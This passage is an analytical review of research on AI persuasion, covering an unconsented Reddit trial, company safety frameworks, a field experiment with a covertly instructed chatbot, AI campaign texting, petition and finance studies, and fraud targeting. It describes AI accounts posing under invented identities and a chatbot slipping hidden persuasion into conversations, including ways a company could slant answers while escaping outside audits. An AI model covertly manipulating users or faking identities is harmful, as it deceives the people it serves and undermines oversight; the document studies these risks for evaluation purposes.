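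The outcomes differ too. A delta comes from the person whose opinion is at stake, which is an advantage over a bystander's grade, but it can mark a small change. The abstract reproduces a human exchange in which someone awards a delta to a reply that raised factors they had not considered, with no sign that they have given up their original view.

Other differences probably favoured the live accounts. OpenAI compared its models with human replies that it had selected as persuasive, whereas the Zurich team's 3% covers all direct human replies, including careless ones. Some of the AI accounts invented identities. Linch cites three, which posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Claims like these can win an argument by giving the writer an authority that nobody can check, and we don't know how many of the deltas depended on them.

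The trial's team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, because the rest had since been deleted. If people who were not persuaded were more likely to delete their posts, the reported success rate is too high. The team scrapped the study after a public backlash, so its results exist only in the extended abstract, without the full analysis other researchers would need to check them.

Even so, a rate of 17% against 3% is a large difference, and these problems probably don't explain all of it. The trial is decent evidence that AI can write unusually effective replies for people who have publicly asked to be argued with. But those people, like the participants in a laboratory test, had already agreed to read the arguments.

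### The ethics of the trial

The forum's users had not consented to the research and had no chance to withdraw. Many posted about things that mattered to them, and some received replies based on invented experiences. The team also guessed sensitive facts about users, such as their ethnicity and political views, to influence them.

The researchers defended the study by saying that the university's ethics committee had approved it and that one of them had checked every comment for harmful or unethical content. They also promised to tell the community afterwards. Their scientific argument was that paid participants who know they are being observed may behave differently from other people, and that malicious groups could already run such campaigns in secret. The check on comments is hard to take seriously if it let through a made-up account of rape. The scientific argument is stronger, but it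 supports some kind of field experiment rather than this one, because the team could have banned invented identities and still measured persuasion on a live forum.

Linch calls the trial unethical but argues that this makes it more realistic, since people who use AI for harmful persuasion will also lie. The lying is realistic, but it does not make the forum a realistic place to study fraud. A company also could not responsibly make such a trial a routine part of releasing a model.

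### Persuasion in safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous AI abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that the company now tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement qualified. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

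The announcement does not specify which criterion persuasion failed. The last seems the most likely, because persuasion usually works slowly and people can change their minds back, though money lost to a fraudster is harder to recover. The critical review *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects that OpenAI no longer even lists persuasion among the risks for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

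OpenAI's approach has some merit, because an investigation into a real influence operation can show whom it reached and what it tried, which a grade from 1 to 5 cannot. But investigations can begin only after someone has misused the model, and they cover only the cases that investigators detect. A test before release could at least show investigators that a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

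Google moved in the opposite direction, adding harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. It kept the category in version 3.1, from April 2026, the newest that Google DeepMind lists. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings and could reasonably cause severe additional harm. Before publicly releasing a model that reached this threshold, Google would have to add safeguards and document why the remaining risk was acceptable. Google still calls the threshold exploratory. It recommends only moderate security against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself.

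xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) also includes an assessment of harmful manipulation, so OpenAI's decision did not settle the matter for the industry.

The EU takes a third approach. Its AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues note that the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the Act, also defines harmful manipulation mainly by its results. The code lists it as one of four major risks that companies should assess, alongside cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI. A company that signs the code therefore needs a way to assess manipulation even if its own framework leaves it out.

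Neither OpenAI's old threshold nor Google's current one is based on measurements of real-world harm. OpenAI compared its models with Reddit users, and beating 95% of their replies has no known relationship to the number of people a model could defraud. Google's definition mentions severe harm, but its test measures opinions, petitions and small bonuses, and the company has published no method for estimating severe harm from those results. Its staff can consider real incidents when they assess a model, but the framework sets no number of incidents or amount of money lost that would meet the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, criticises the framework more generally for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

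Google has done more to connect its tests to the real world for other risks than for manipulation. For cyberattacks, its researchers studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years, and asked specialists what each stage had cost and how much of it AI could automate. For biological weapons, they considered early results from a trial testing whether chatbots help novices with real laboratory work. For manipulation, Google started from a list of possible harms and its own experts' judgement about which were most plausible. It could instead break a set of large frauds into stages, such as finding victims, gaining their trust and collecting the money, and estimate how much cheaper or more effective a model would make each stage.

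## Whether people receive the message in ordinary use

Laboratory tests pay participants to see a message and attend to it. A campaign or company has to reach people and get their attention in some other way.

In *Reconciling conflicting results derived from experimental and survey studies of attitude change* (1959), the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain why experiments tended to find that messages changed attitudes a lot, while surveys of the public found that they changed very little. Part of his explanation was that people in an experiment see whatever the researcher shows them, whereas people in ordinary life choose what they see. They often choose material they already agree with, so a message mostly reaches people it can't persuade much further.

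The experiments and surveys also differed in other ways, including their topics and audiences, so Hovland could not tell how much of the gap came from choice. A cleaner approach is to run a laboratory experiment and a field experiment at the same time. The political scientists Jennifer Jerit, Jason Barabas and Scott Clifford did this in *Comparing contemporaneous laboratory and field experiments on media effects* (2013), which Velez and colleagues cite among the studies that found larger effects in experiments than in the real world. Velez and colleagues ran a similar comparison for AI in 2026, testing both kinds of persuasion on the same pool of people.

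### A chatbot with a hidden instruction

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Users noticed almost immediately. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a company could achieve by inserting claims more subtly.

The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, voice and a phone app. It ran on the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 by default, and users could switch to Claude Sonnet 5. In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. Participants who already used another AI could start by giving the new chatbot a document describing their preferences. For the first four weeks the researchers paid participants to do ordinary tasks with it, such as planning a trip. Average trust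 in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 active users to one of three groups for eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a policy of regular cash payments to everyone.
- Another 1,106 people used the chatbot without that instruction.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but in the final survey they had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income, like those in earlier laboratory tests.

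Under the hidden instruction, the chatbot could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only if the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs, taxes or poverty. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it connects to many everyday topics, both of which should have made covert persuasion easier.

The covert effect of 0.034 SD is about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, and its margin of error runs from zero to 0.069 SD. Velez and colleagues compare it to the small effect of campaign advertisements on how much people like a candidate. Seven weekly surveys during the eight weeks detected no effect and no sign of one building up. The single open conversation had an effect of 0.36 SD.

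### How much of the argument got through

The covert group had 92,308 conversations, and the chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of them. Four in ten people never saw it mentioned. People whose chatbot argued for basic income averaged 3.0 conversations that mentioned it, compared with 1.8 for those whose chatbot argued against it, because the case in favour was easier to work in naturally.

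Even these figures depended on a change made during the study. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the argument, but after five weeks only a third had. For all three groups, they then added an economic news story to each user's daily digest and put suggested questions about the economy on the home page. The share who had encountered the argument nearly doubled in the remaining three weeks. At the earlier pace, reaching the same share would have taken another 11 weeks.

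Most other political topics would have offered fewer chances to persuade users. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations on the platform, and everyday money and work in 4.5%. The war in Iran came up in 0.7%, immigration in 0.3% and abortion in 0.04%. A company that wanted to shift opinions on abortion without raising the subject itself would have had a chance to do so in about one in 2,500 conversations.

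Commercial chatbots seem to be similar. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%. Politics, policy and social issues more broadly came up in 5.75%.

A small share of conversations can still reach a fair proportion of people over time. Members of the covert group averaged 65 conversations in eight weeks. Someone who kept up that pace and talked about elections as often as Claude's users did would have about one conversation on the subject every six months. Across all the users of a popular chatbot, that is a great many conversations. However, the people who start them are probably those most interested in politics, whose views tend to be the hardest to change.

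### Why the covert effect was so small

The 0.034 SD figure is an *intent-to-treat* effect, meaning that it compares everyone in the covert group with everyone outside it, whether or not the chatbot argued with them. This is the right number for a company estimating what it would gain by changing the chatbot's instructions, because some of the company's users would also give the chatbot no chance to argue with them.

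The intent-to-treat effect is the wrong number for judging how persuasive the argument was to people who saw it. To estimate that, researchers usually divide the intent-to-treat effect by the share of people whom the assignment caused to see the argument. They can't just compare people who saw the argument with people who didn't, because someone who often asks a chatbot about money and jobs may differ in other ways from someone who asks about recipes.

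In this experiment that share was 51%, lower than the 60% who saw any mention of basic income, because some mentions did not argue for the chatbot's assigned side. If the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never met the argument, the whole effect came from the 51% who did. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives about 0.067, and Velez and colleagues report 0.068 from the unrounded figures. Statisticians call this the *complier average causal effect*, meaning the average effect on people who received the treatment because of the group they were in.

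So the rarity of the covert argument explains a factor of about two. The open conversation was still about five times as persuasive as the covert argument was to people who encountered it.

Length probably explains a good part of that remaining factor. In the covert conversations that mentioned basic income, the sentences naming it typically totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. This fits the British experiments, in which conversations full of factual claims were the most persuasive.

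Timing probably matters too. People answered the questions right after the open conversation, but someone in the covert group might have met the argument weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the argument within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect on those who met it was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. It was 0.087 SD among those who had an opening in the previous week. Velez and colleagues warn against reading these as causal estimates, because people's choice of topics determined who was in each group. If the estimates are roughly right, the delay explains a factor of about two in the fivefold difference, and the contrast between a passing remark and a full conversation explains the remaining factor of about two and a half.

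Velez and colleagues also used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the chatbot would get a chance to argue. The top third went on to have 1.87 persuasive conversations on average and the bottom third 0.78, but the effect on people's views was no larger in the top third. This is only weak evidence that the remarks barely worked, because even if every conversation had added the same amount of persuasion, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD, which is too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

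An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that a hidden instruction can work reasonably well once the topic comes up. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. Half got a version instructed to argue that social media is good for mental health, and half got a balanced version. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one, and 0.10 SD remained three weeks later. That chatbot argued at length, whereas the one in the main experiment had a sentence or two. Secrecy does not seem to weaken an argument in itself, but a chatbot has to argue rarely and briefly to stay unnoticed.

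The tenfold gap may also understate the difference between a typical laboratory test and ordinary use. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues tested open conversations about basic income on 1,000 people from Prolific. DeepSeek moved them by 0.56 SD and Claude by 0.82 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the voters in the main study. Prolific's users may be easier to persuade, or the voters may have become less likely to change their answers after weekly surveys about basic income. The covert effect was 16 to 24 times smaller than the effects on Prolific.

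### The cost of being noticed

Users noticed the covert persuasion slightly. On five-point scales, Velez and colleagues found that people in the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher than the control group did for "trying to persuade" them and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also 0.13 points less willing to recommend it to a friend and 0.14 points less inclined to keep using it. These differences are small, but each is more than twice as large as the 0.05-point change in opinions about basic income, so a company would have damaged users' goodwill more than it changed their opinions.

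The covert group sent about as many messages as the other participants and trusted the platform just as much. The message count is weak evidence that a company's users would stay, because the researchers paid people $4 for every week in which they held at least ten conversations, while users of a free product can leave if they find it annoying.

People noticed the open persuasion far more. They rated that chatbot 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade them than the control group rated a chatbot that talked about autumn, and their overall opinion of the conversation was 0.45 SD worse. The chatbot still changed their minds, so recognising persuasion evidently does not stop it from working in a single conversation. The disadvantage to the persuader comes later, when people decide whether to come back, and a laboratory test cannot measure it because participants don't need to return.

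This drawback matters more to a company with a popular chatbot, which depends on returning users and has a reputation to lose, than to a fraudster, who can open another account after losing one. The finding is therefore more reassuring about AI companies than about people who use AI to contact strangers.

Velez and colleagues add that outsiders could catch a company by sending its chatbot the same questions over time and checking whether the answers become more political. This would work well against a chatbot that pushed everyone in one direction, but their own chatbot would have been harder to catch because it argued against whatever each user already believed. An auditor whose new account showed no opinions might have seen nothing unusual, or arguments on both sides.

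### What a more determined company could do

Several features of the experiment made covert persuasion easier than it would usually be. Basic income is an obscure issue, and politicians from Donald Trump to Bernie Sanders have shown some interest in some form of it. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarising issues. The payments and the added economic news also created openings for persuasion that ordinary use would not.

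Other features of the study made persuasion harder. The instruction was mild, and the researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to be more persuasive or give it slanted sources. Participants had known the chatbot for only four weeks, and the consent form had told them that they might encounter persuasive information. They were also an unusual group. Fewer than one in a thousand of those invited enrolled, and those who did were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters in general.

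A company could also lean left or right whenever politics came up, instead of pushing a single issue. That would affect many more conversations but give auditors more to find. Or it could slant its answers only when users asked about an issue, so that it would not have to change the subject and a long answer would not look odd. The secret trial on Reddit similarly replied to people who had publicly asked for counter-arguments, and who were therefore more likely to read them. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is good evidence that slipping remarks into unrelated conversations achieves little, but it provides much less evidence about slanted answers to questions that people want answered.

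### What it costs to get a voter to talk

Campaigns do not own a popular chatbot, so they have to bring people to one. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and says getting someone's attention is the difficult part. Chen and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of both. In their receive-and-accept framework, the cost of persuading one voter is the cost of reaching someone divided by the chance that reaching them changes their view.

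They tried three ways of getting Americans to talk to a chatbot: advertisements on Meta's platforms that offered no payment, advertisements there with the $1 offer, and recruitment through Prolific. They compared the cost of each with the cost of showing people a video advertisement on YouTube.

| Method | Cost per conversation or view | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
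| Meta advertisement | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube video | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

Hedrih (2026), in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, reports that the version in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* gives almost the same range for chatbots, $48 to $75. Simon cites that range as a sign that persuasion is now, in theory, "dirt cheap".

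The comparison depends almost entirely on two assumptions about how much of a laboratory effect remains in the real world. In the survey experiment, the chatbot and a video were about equally persuasive, and both raised support for a policy by around 5 percentage points five weeks later. Chen and colleagues assumed that all of the chatbot's effect would remain in the real world, but only 1% of the video's, which was the lowest estimate in their survey of experts. At the median estimate of about 14%, the video would cost roughly $7 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot figures.

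Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison treats the two methods unevenly. They also found from reading transcripts that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than people from Prolific, so the full 5 points probably overstates the effect on people recruited by the advertisements. In the Meta cost figures, anyone who typed a single statement counts as having had a conversation. If we count only people who made at least two statements, the cost with the $1 offer rises from $53 to about $73. A "persuaded voter" here is someone who changed their mind about a policy, which may not change how they vote.

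So the estimates do not show that chatbots are cheaper than advertising. There is stronger evidence that their scale is limited. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and having a chatbot talk to all of them would yield about 5,500 votes even if the full effect lasted. YouTube estimated that a month of advertising could reach 42 million people.

The paid Meta advertisement later became an example of how few people will talk politics with an AI. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on an August 2026 news feature in *Science*, reports that the feature described the trial. In Huxiu's retelling, 73 of about 8,000 people who saw the offer had a conversation of at least two rounds.

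These numbers match the trial that Chen and colleagues first reported in May 2025. But another 29 people made one statement and stopped, so 102 of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement (1.2%) started a conversation. The other 8,000 or so scrolled past it, as people do with most advertisements. They didn't refuse to talk about politics, since nobody had asked them directly. The trial is therefore a fair measure of how well a campaign could recruit people this way, but a poor measure of how willing people are to discuss politics with a chatbot they already use. Huxiu makes much the same point, noting that many people now choose to talk to AI about the news.

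### Replies to AI campaign texts

In the American midterm campaigns of 2026, some candidates sent their chatbots to voters by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes systems that can hold thousands of conversations a day, record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. A person usually writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies, a Republican strategist told NPR in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*

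One of the larger efforts was in that year's race for a seat on the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Defend Our Courts, a group aligned with the Democrats, hired the company Convos to text voters on behalf of Chris Taylor, the liberal candidate, who won. According to Wisconsin Public Radio, the texts went to voters the group had identified as undecided and introduced the sender as a virtual assistant that could answer questions. Deseret News (2026) reports that Convos messaged more than a million voters and had more than 10,000 conversations in under three weeks.

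Vector Political, another supplier, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million texts in 2026 and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations. Akillion and Subtext reported a 2% response rate for a campaign of nearly 71,000 texts, according to TelcoNews.

| Contact | Number sent or shown | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | 8,253 people | 102 | 1.2% |
| Convos in Wisconsin | Over 1 million voters | Over 10,000 | About 1% |
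| Vector Political | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 | 0.8–1.2% |
| Akillion and Subtext | Nearly 71,000 texts | About 1,400 | 2% |

The companies sell these services and have reason to choose flattering numbers. Akillion and Subtext also advertise a peak response rate of 4.77%, which they describe as nearly five times the industry standard, so by their account about 1% is normal. Vector Political says that 5–10% of people respond, which at first seems inconsistent with its own totals. The rate and the totals could both be right if the company texts each person five to ten times, or if many of the responses are requests to stop, which it does not count as conversations.

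At a reply rate of 1%, a texting campaign can persuade only a small share of the people it contacts. If each of the 10,000 conversations in Wisconsin had the lasting 5-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed for their chatbot, the million texts would have changed about 500 minds. None of the suppliers has published a measurement of how many minds its texts changed. The same reply rate could be enough for a fraudster, since a few replies from the right people may bring in a lot of money.

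The conversations are also much shorter than those in the laboratory. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, told NPR that its chatbots open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. The AI in the contest with human experts, by contrast, needed long, fast replies to beat the debaters. Vector Political says that 10–20% of the people who respond exchange ten or more texts. Given its conversation totals, that works out to one or two long exchanges for every thousand texts.

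Telling people that they are talking to an AI may lower the reply rate further. Campaigns in California and North Dakota have to say in the first message if the recipient is talking to a virtual assistant. In the first survey experiment by Chen and colleagues, a chatbot that said it was an AI was as persuasive as one that claimed to be human. But the participants were paid to have the conversation, so the experiment could not show whether the label would have deterred them from starting one.

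A count of replies leaves out some advantages of texting. Carroll told Deseret News that recipients can text back questions at any time until the election, so a voter who ignored the first message may still start a conversation once the race interests them. The chatbots also collect information about voters' concerns, which campaigns can use to shape later messages.

Voters have limited patience for political texts, so each campaign's messages leave less of it for the others. One Ohio voter told NPR that she receives up to five political texts a day and finds them "super, super annoying." Jessica Alter of Tech for Campaigns, a group that helps Democrats with digital marketing, said that political texting worked until campaigns overused it. AI makes each conversation cheaper, which gives campaigns a reason to send even more texts. Convos worked on 10 campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for more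 than 100 in 2026.

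## Whether changed attitudes last and lead to action

Most of the harm people fear from AI persuasion happens only when someone acts, such as by voting, sending money or giving up a treatment. Researchers usually measure attitudes rather than actions because ratings are cheap to collect on any topic and asking for them harms nobody. The effect on attitudes then serves as a proxy for *d*, the increase in a person's chance of taking the harmful action.

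Nobody knows how many extra actions a ten-point rise in agreement produces. Attitude tests could still rank models or techniques by danger if larger effects on attitudes came with larger effects on behaviour, but even that looks doubtful.

### Asking people to sign real petitions

The best test so far is in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults from Prolific. Each experiment used eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament, the treatment of pigs and the protection of trees. Participants rated their support for a petition, talked with an AI for about seven minutes and rated it again. The researchers then invited them to sign, and counted them as having signed only if they entered their name and email address on a separate page and agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind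 the petition.

In the persuasion groups, the AI had instructions to get a signature without revealing that aim. The control group had the usual neutral conversation and the same chance to sign.

In the first experiment, in September 2025, the persuasive conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points. People also gave the organisation 8p more from a bonus of between 50p and £4. They could then click a button up to 100 times to earn the organisation more money. This was the most tedious task the researchers set, and the AI added only 2.3 clicks. That effect was no longer statistically significant without the petition on child poverty.

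In the second experiment, run in March 2026, the AI raised petition signing by 19.7 points. The researchers had written new instructions to get people to act, but these explain only part of the improvement over the first experiment. An instruction to give facts about the issue, used in both experiments, raised signing by about 12 points in the first and 16.2 in the second. Newer models and different petitions probably account for that difference.

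Results for the same instruction show why attitude change is a doubtful guide to action. In the first experiment, the instruction raised support for the petition by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 for other persuasive instructions, but it produced no more signatures than the others did. In the second, it was again among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes, but it was the least effective at getting people to sign. Signing rose by 21.2 percentage points when the AI got people to plan when and how they would act, by 20.6 when it led them from shared values to an explicit pledge, and by 23.7 when it could choose freely among all the strategies.

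The versions of the AI that people said they learned more from also tended to change attitudes more, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two experiments. The correlations between reported learning and signing were slightly negative. So the leading explanation for AI's advantage over human debaters, that it delivers more factual claims, may not apply when the aim is to get people to act.

### What the missing correlation can support

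The researchers also checked whether the versions that changed attitudes most won the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions in the first experiment, which combined five models with three kinds of instruction, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two effects rose together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

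These correlations are much less certain than the number of participants suggests, because each version counts as a single data point, however many people talked to it. By a standard calculation, a correlation of 0.05 across 15 versions is compatible with a true value between about −0.5 and 0.5, and a correlation of 0.18 across eight versions is compatible with one between about −0.6 and 0.8. The experiments could therefore easily have missed a fairly strong relationship.

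The signing effects also varied little, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, while the effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD. So little variation in signing effects makes a correlation between the two hard to detect. Judging by the researchers' test of whether the strategies differed, chance alone would produce roughly a third of the observed variation in signing effects.

The persuaders were also all fairly similar, since each was a capable chatbot that talked with paid participants for several minutes. If the comparison had included a leaflet or a much weaker model, the persuaders that changed attitudes more might well have gained more signatures too. A correlation across chatbot versions also needn't hold across individuals, so the people whose support rose most may still have been the most likely to sign.

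The result for the factual instruction is more convincing than either correlation, because it appeared in both experiments and the researchers had committed to the analysis before running the second. It suggests that a developer who used attitude scores to find the most dangerous way of prompting a model could pick the wrong one. The mistake would be moderate here, since even the weakest strategy had more than two thirds of the effect of the strongest.

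### Persuading opponents and mobilising supporters

Political campaigners distinguish between persuasion, in the narrow sense of changing people's minds, and mobilisation, getting people who already agree to act. In the petition experiments, attitudes changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while signing rose mainly among those who did. Supporters had less room to raise their ratings, but the researchers checked and concluded that this did not explain the pattern.

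Suppose people sign a petition only if their support is above 80 on a 100-point scale. A chatbot that moves a sceptic from 20 to 40 has a large effect on attitude but gets no signature. A chatbot that talks to someone who is already at 85 but hasn't got round to signing may get a signature without changing the rating. An attitude test would rank the first chatbot higher, even though only the second could get a signature.

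Many persuasion tests concentrate on the people least likely to act. Velez and colleagues, for example, had their chatbot argue against each participant's existing view. That is a sensible way to measure how far people's views can change, but someone trying to bring about a harmful act would do better to target people who are already tempted to commit it. Published rankings of models by attitude change, including the one that put Claude first, do not show which model would be best at getting such people to act.

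An AI that argues for something false can also change people's beliefs without much changing what they do. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), models argued for or against a conspiracy theory with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about it. The models changed belief substantially in both directions. Participants then wrote mock social media posts. Those who had heard the case against the theory wrote much better posts, but the case in favour had little effect on what people wrote. Nobody was going to read the posts, so this is only modest evidence about what people would really share. Judging by the posts, though, a test of belief alone would have overstated the risk of the misleading chatbot spreading the theory.

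### How long the effects last

Early evidence suggested that AI persuasion might be unusually durable. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), GPT-4 argued with people about a conspiracy theory they believed. Participants' belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was just as large two months later.

Political attitudes have been less stable. The table shows how much of the immediate effect remained in four sets of experiments.

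| Experiment | Time since conversation | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|
| Velez and colleagues, social media and mental health | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, the *Science* experiments | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Lin and colleagues, election candidates | Over 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, the contest with experts | 5–10 months | 14% |

The last row comes from the longest follow-up. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked the people who had talked with an AI, a debater, a canvasser or an ordinary Prolific worker to rate their attitudes again, and 2,782 did. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. AI's advantage had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. The margin of error around the 1.9 points runs from 0.4 to 3.3, so the measurement taken straight after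 the conversation overstated the lasting effect by a factor of roughly four to thirty.

Effects seem to fade quickly at first and then more slowly. If 60% of the remaining effect faded every month, only 1% would be left after five months. The experiments used different models and issues, so their results can't be read as a single curve, but the 14% of the effect left after a median of ten months is far more than a constant 60% monthly loss would leave.

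How long a change lasts probably also depends on the subject, because people keep hearing both sides of a political issue, whereas few things in daily life would rebuild a belief in a particular conspiracy theory. Some changes in how people see themselves may also last for a while. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) found that an AI conversation made people rate themselves as more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect had not faded after 14 days. However, two weeks is a short time, and the study relied on self-ratings. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction reversed the effect of an AI arguing for a conspiracy theory, but in ordinary life somebody would have to deliver that correction.

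The fading of persuasive effects protects people only when there is a delay between the persuasion and the act. A campaign can save its conversations for the last week before an election, and a fraudster can ask for money immediately. The petition signatures stayed valid however the signers felt a month later, and the organisations now had their email addresses. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants in the charity experiment a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much participants gave this time, but the charity still had the first donations.

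Repeated conversations might renew the effect or add to it. Effects did not build up over the eight weeks of covert persuasion, but that persuasion consisted of passing remarks, and nobody has run the equivalent test with full persuasive conversations.

### From signatures to savings

There is less evidence about actions that require more than a signature or a few pence, and each study of them leaves out something important.

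Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, come closest to measuring a financial loss. Their participants set up a savings plan in an online experiment and chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index. One fund charged less for each purchase, and the other took a smaller percentage at the end. For someone who pays in an amount *x* each period, the final value is

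(*x* − purchase fee) × (1 − final fee) × growth of the index

The growth term is the same for both funds, so the fund that leaves more after fees for a given *x* is better however the market performs. Suppose one fund charges 2 per purchase and 10% at the end, while the other charges 10 per purchase and 2% at the end. Before growth, someone who pays in 200 in a single purchase keeps 178.2 with the first fund and 186.2 with the second. Choosing the first is a mistake whatever the person's attitude to risk, so the choice of fund is a much clearer measure of harm than a changed opinion about a policy.

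A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by 29.3 percentage points, compared with no advice. Telling people that the chatbot belonged to a bank with a financial interest in their choice did not weaken this effect. Untrained human advisers working for a commission cut the share by 13.6 points less than the chatbot did.

This shows that a chatbot can steer people into a worse deal when the right answer is hard to see. But the participants were not investing their own savings, so they had less reason to check the advice. They also had to choose one of the two funds, and redirecting money that someone has already decided to invest is probably easier than persuading them to part with it.

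For health, careers and relationships, the main evidence is a UK AI Security Institute trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 2,302 British adults talked with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the model's advice. The figure was above 60% even for advice that another AI model rated as high-stakes.

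The 75.6% is not an estimate of *d*, because some people may have been about to do what the chatbot advised anyway, such as see a doctor. In the control group, who had talked about their hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Subtracting this from 75.6% doesn't give *d* either, because the two groups received advice about different things. The trial also relied on people's own reports, and the researchers screened out harmful advice, as they had to. The trial shows that people are willing to take a chatbot's advice on serious matters when they have asked for it, but not how many would do something harmful that they would otherwise have avoided.

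Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found no effect on donations when more money was involved. They entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Participants who discussed the decision with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 rated the advice as far more convincing (by 0.91 SD) than those who discussed it with a person. But they pledged £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 after human advice and £30.40 after no advice, and these differences could easily be due to chance.

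The AI in this experiment had instructions to advise, not persuade, and it mostly went along with what people already wanted. When the researchers asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave all £97 to charity all 20 times, but the amounts it suggested to participants averaged £36.70. The experiment therefore does not show that people resist AI persuasion when the sums are larger. It is better evidence against using ratings of how convincing an AI seems as a measure of what it can get people to do.

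It seems likely that *d* falls as an act requires more effort or sacrifice, and the weak result for the clicking task suggests this, but none of these studies varied the effort or sacrifice while keeping everything else the same. None of the participants were asked to hand over money they already had.

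## How fraud selects the people most likely to respond

Fraudsters ask people to hand over money they already have, and most people refuse. Refusals matter less to a fraudster than to a researcher, who has to average over everyone assigned to the conversation. The fraudster can ignore the people who refuse and concentrate on those who don't.

Suppose a laboratory test on a representative sample finds that a gang's conversation raises the chance of sending money by 1 percentage point on average. The gang then messages 1,000,000 people, and 1% of them reply. These 10,000 people are not a random sample, because they all answered a stranger's message. If the conversation raises their chance of sending money by 20 points, the gang gains 2,000 victims instead of the 100 expected from the laboratory average.

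Both figures are compatible with the same test result. If 1% of the population would move by 20 points, they contribute 0.2 points to the average, and the other 99% need to move by only about 0.8 points each to bring it to 1. In the harm formula, *N*, the average *r* and the average *d* are the same in both cases, and only the correlation between *r* and *d* differs. These averages fit any number of victims from zero, if the conversation has no effect on the people who reply, to 10,000, if it persuades all of them and would persuade nobody else. So selection can multiply the simple estimate by up to 100, which is one divided by the reply rate.

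Selection can also work against the persuader, since the voters keenest to discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the hardest to sway. With fraud, it seems much more likely that the people who reply are easier to persuade than average.

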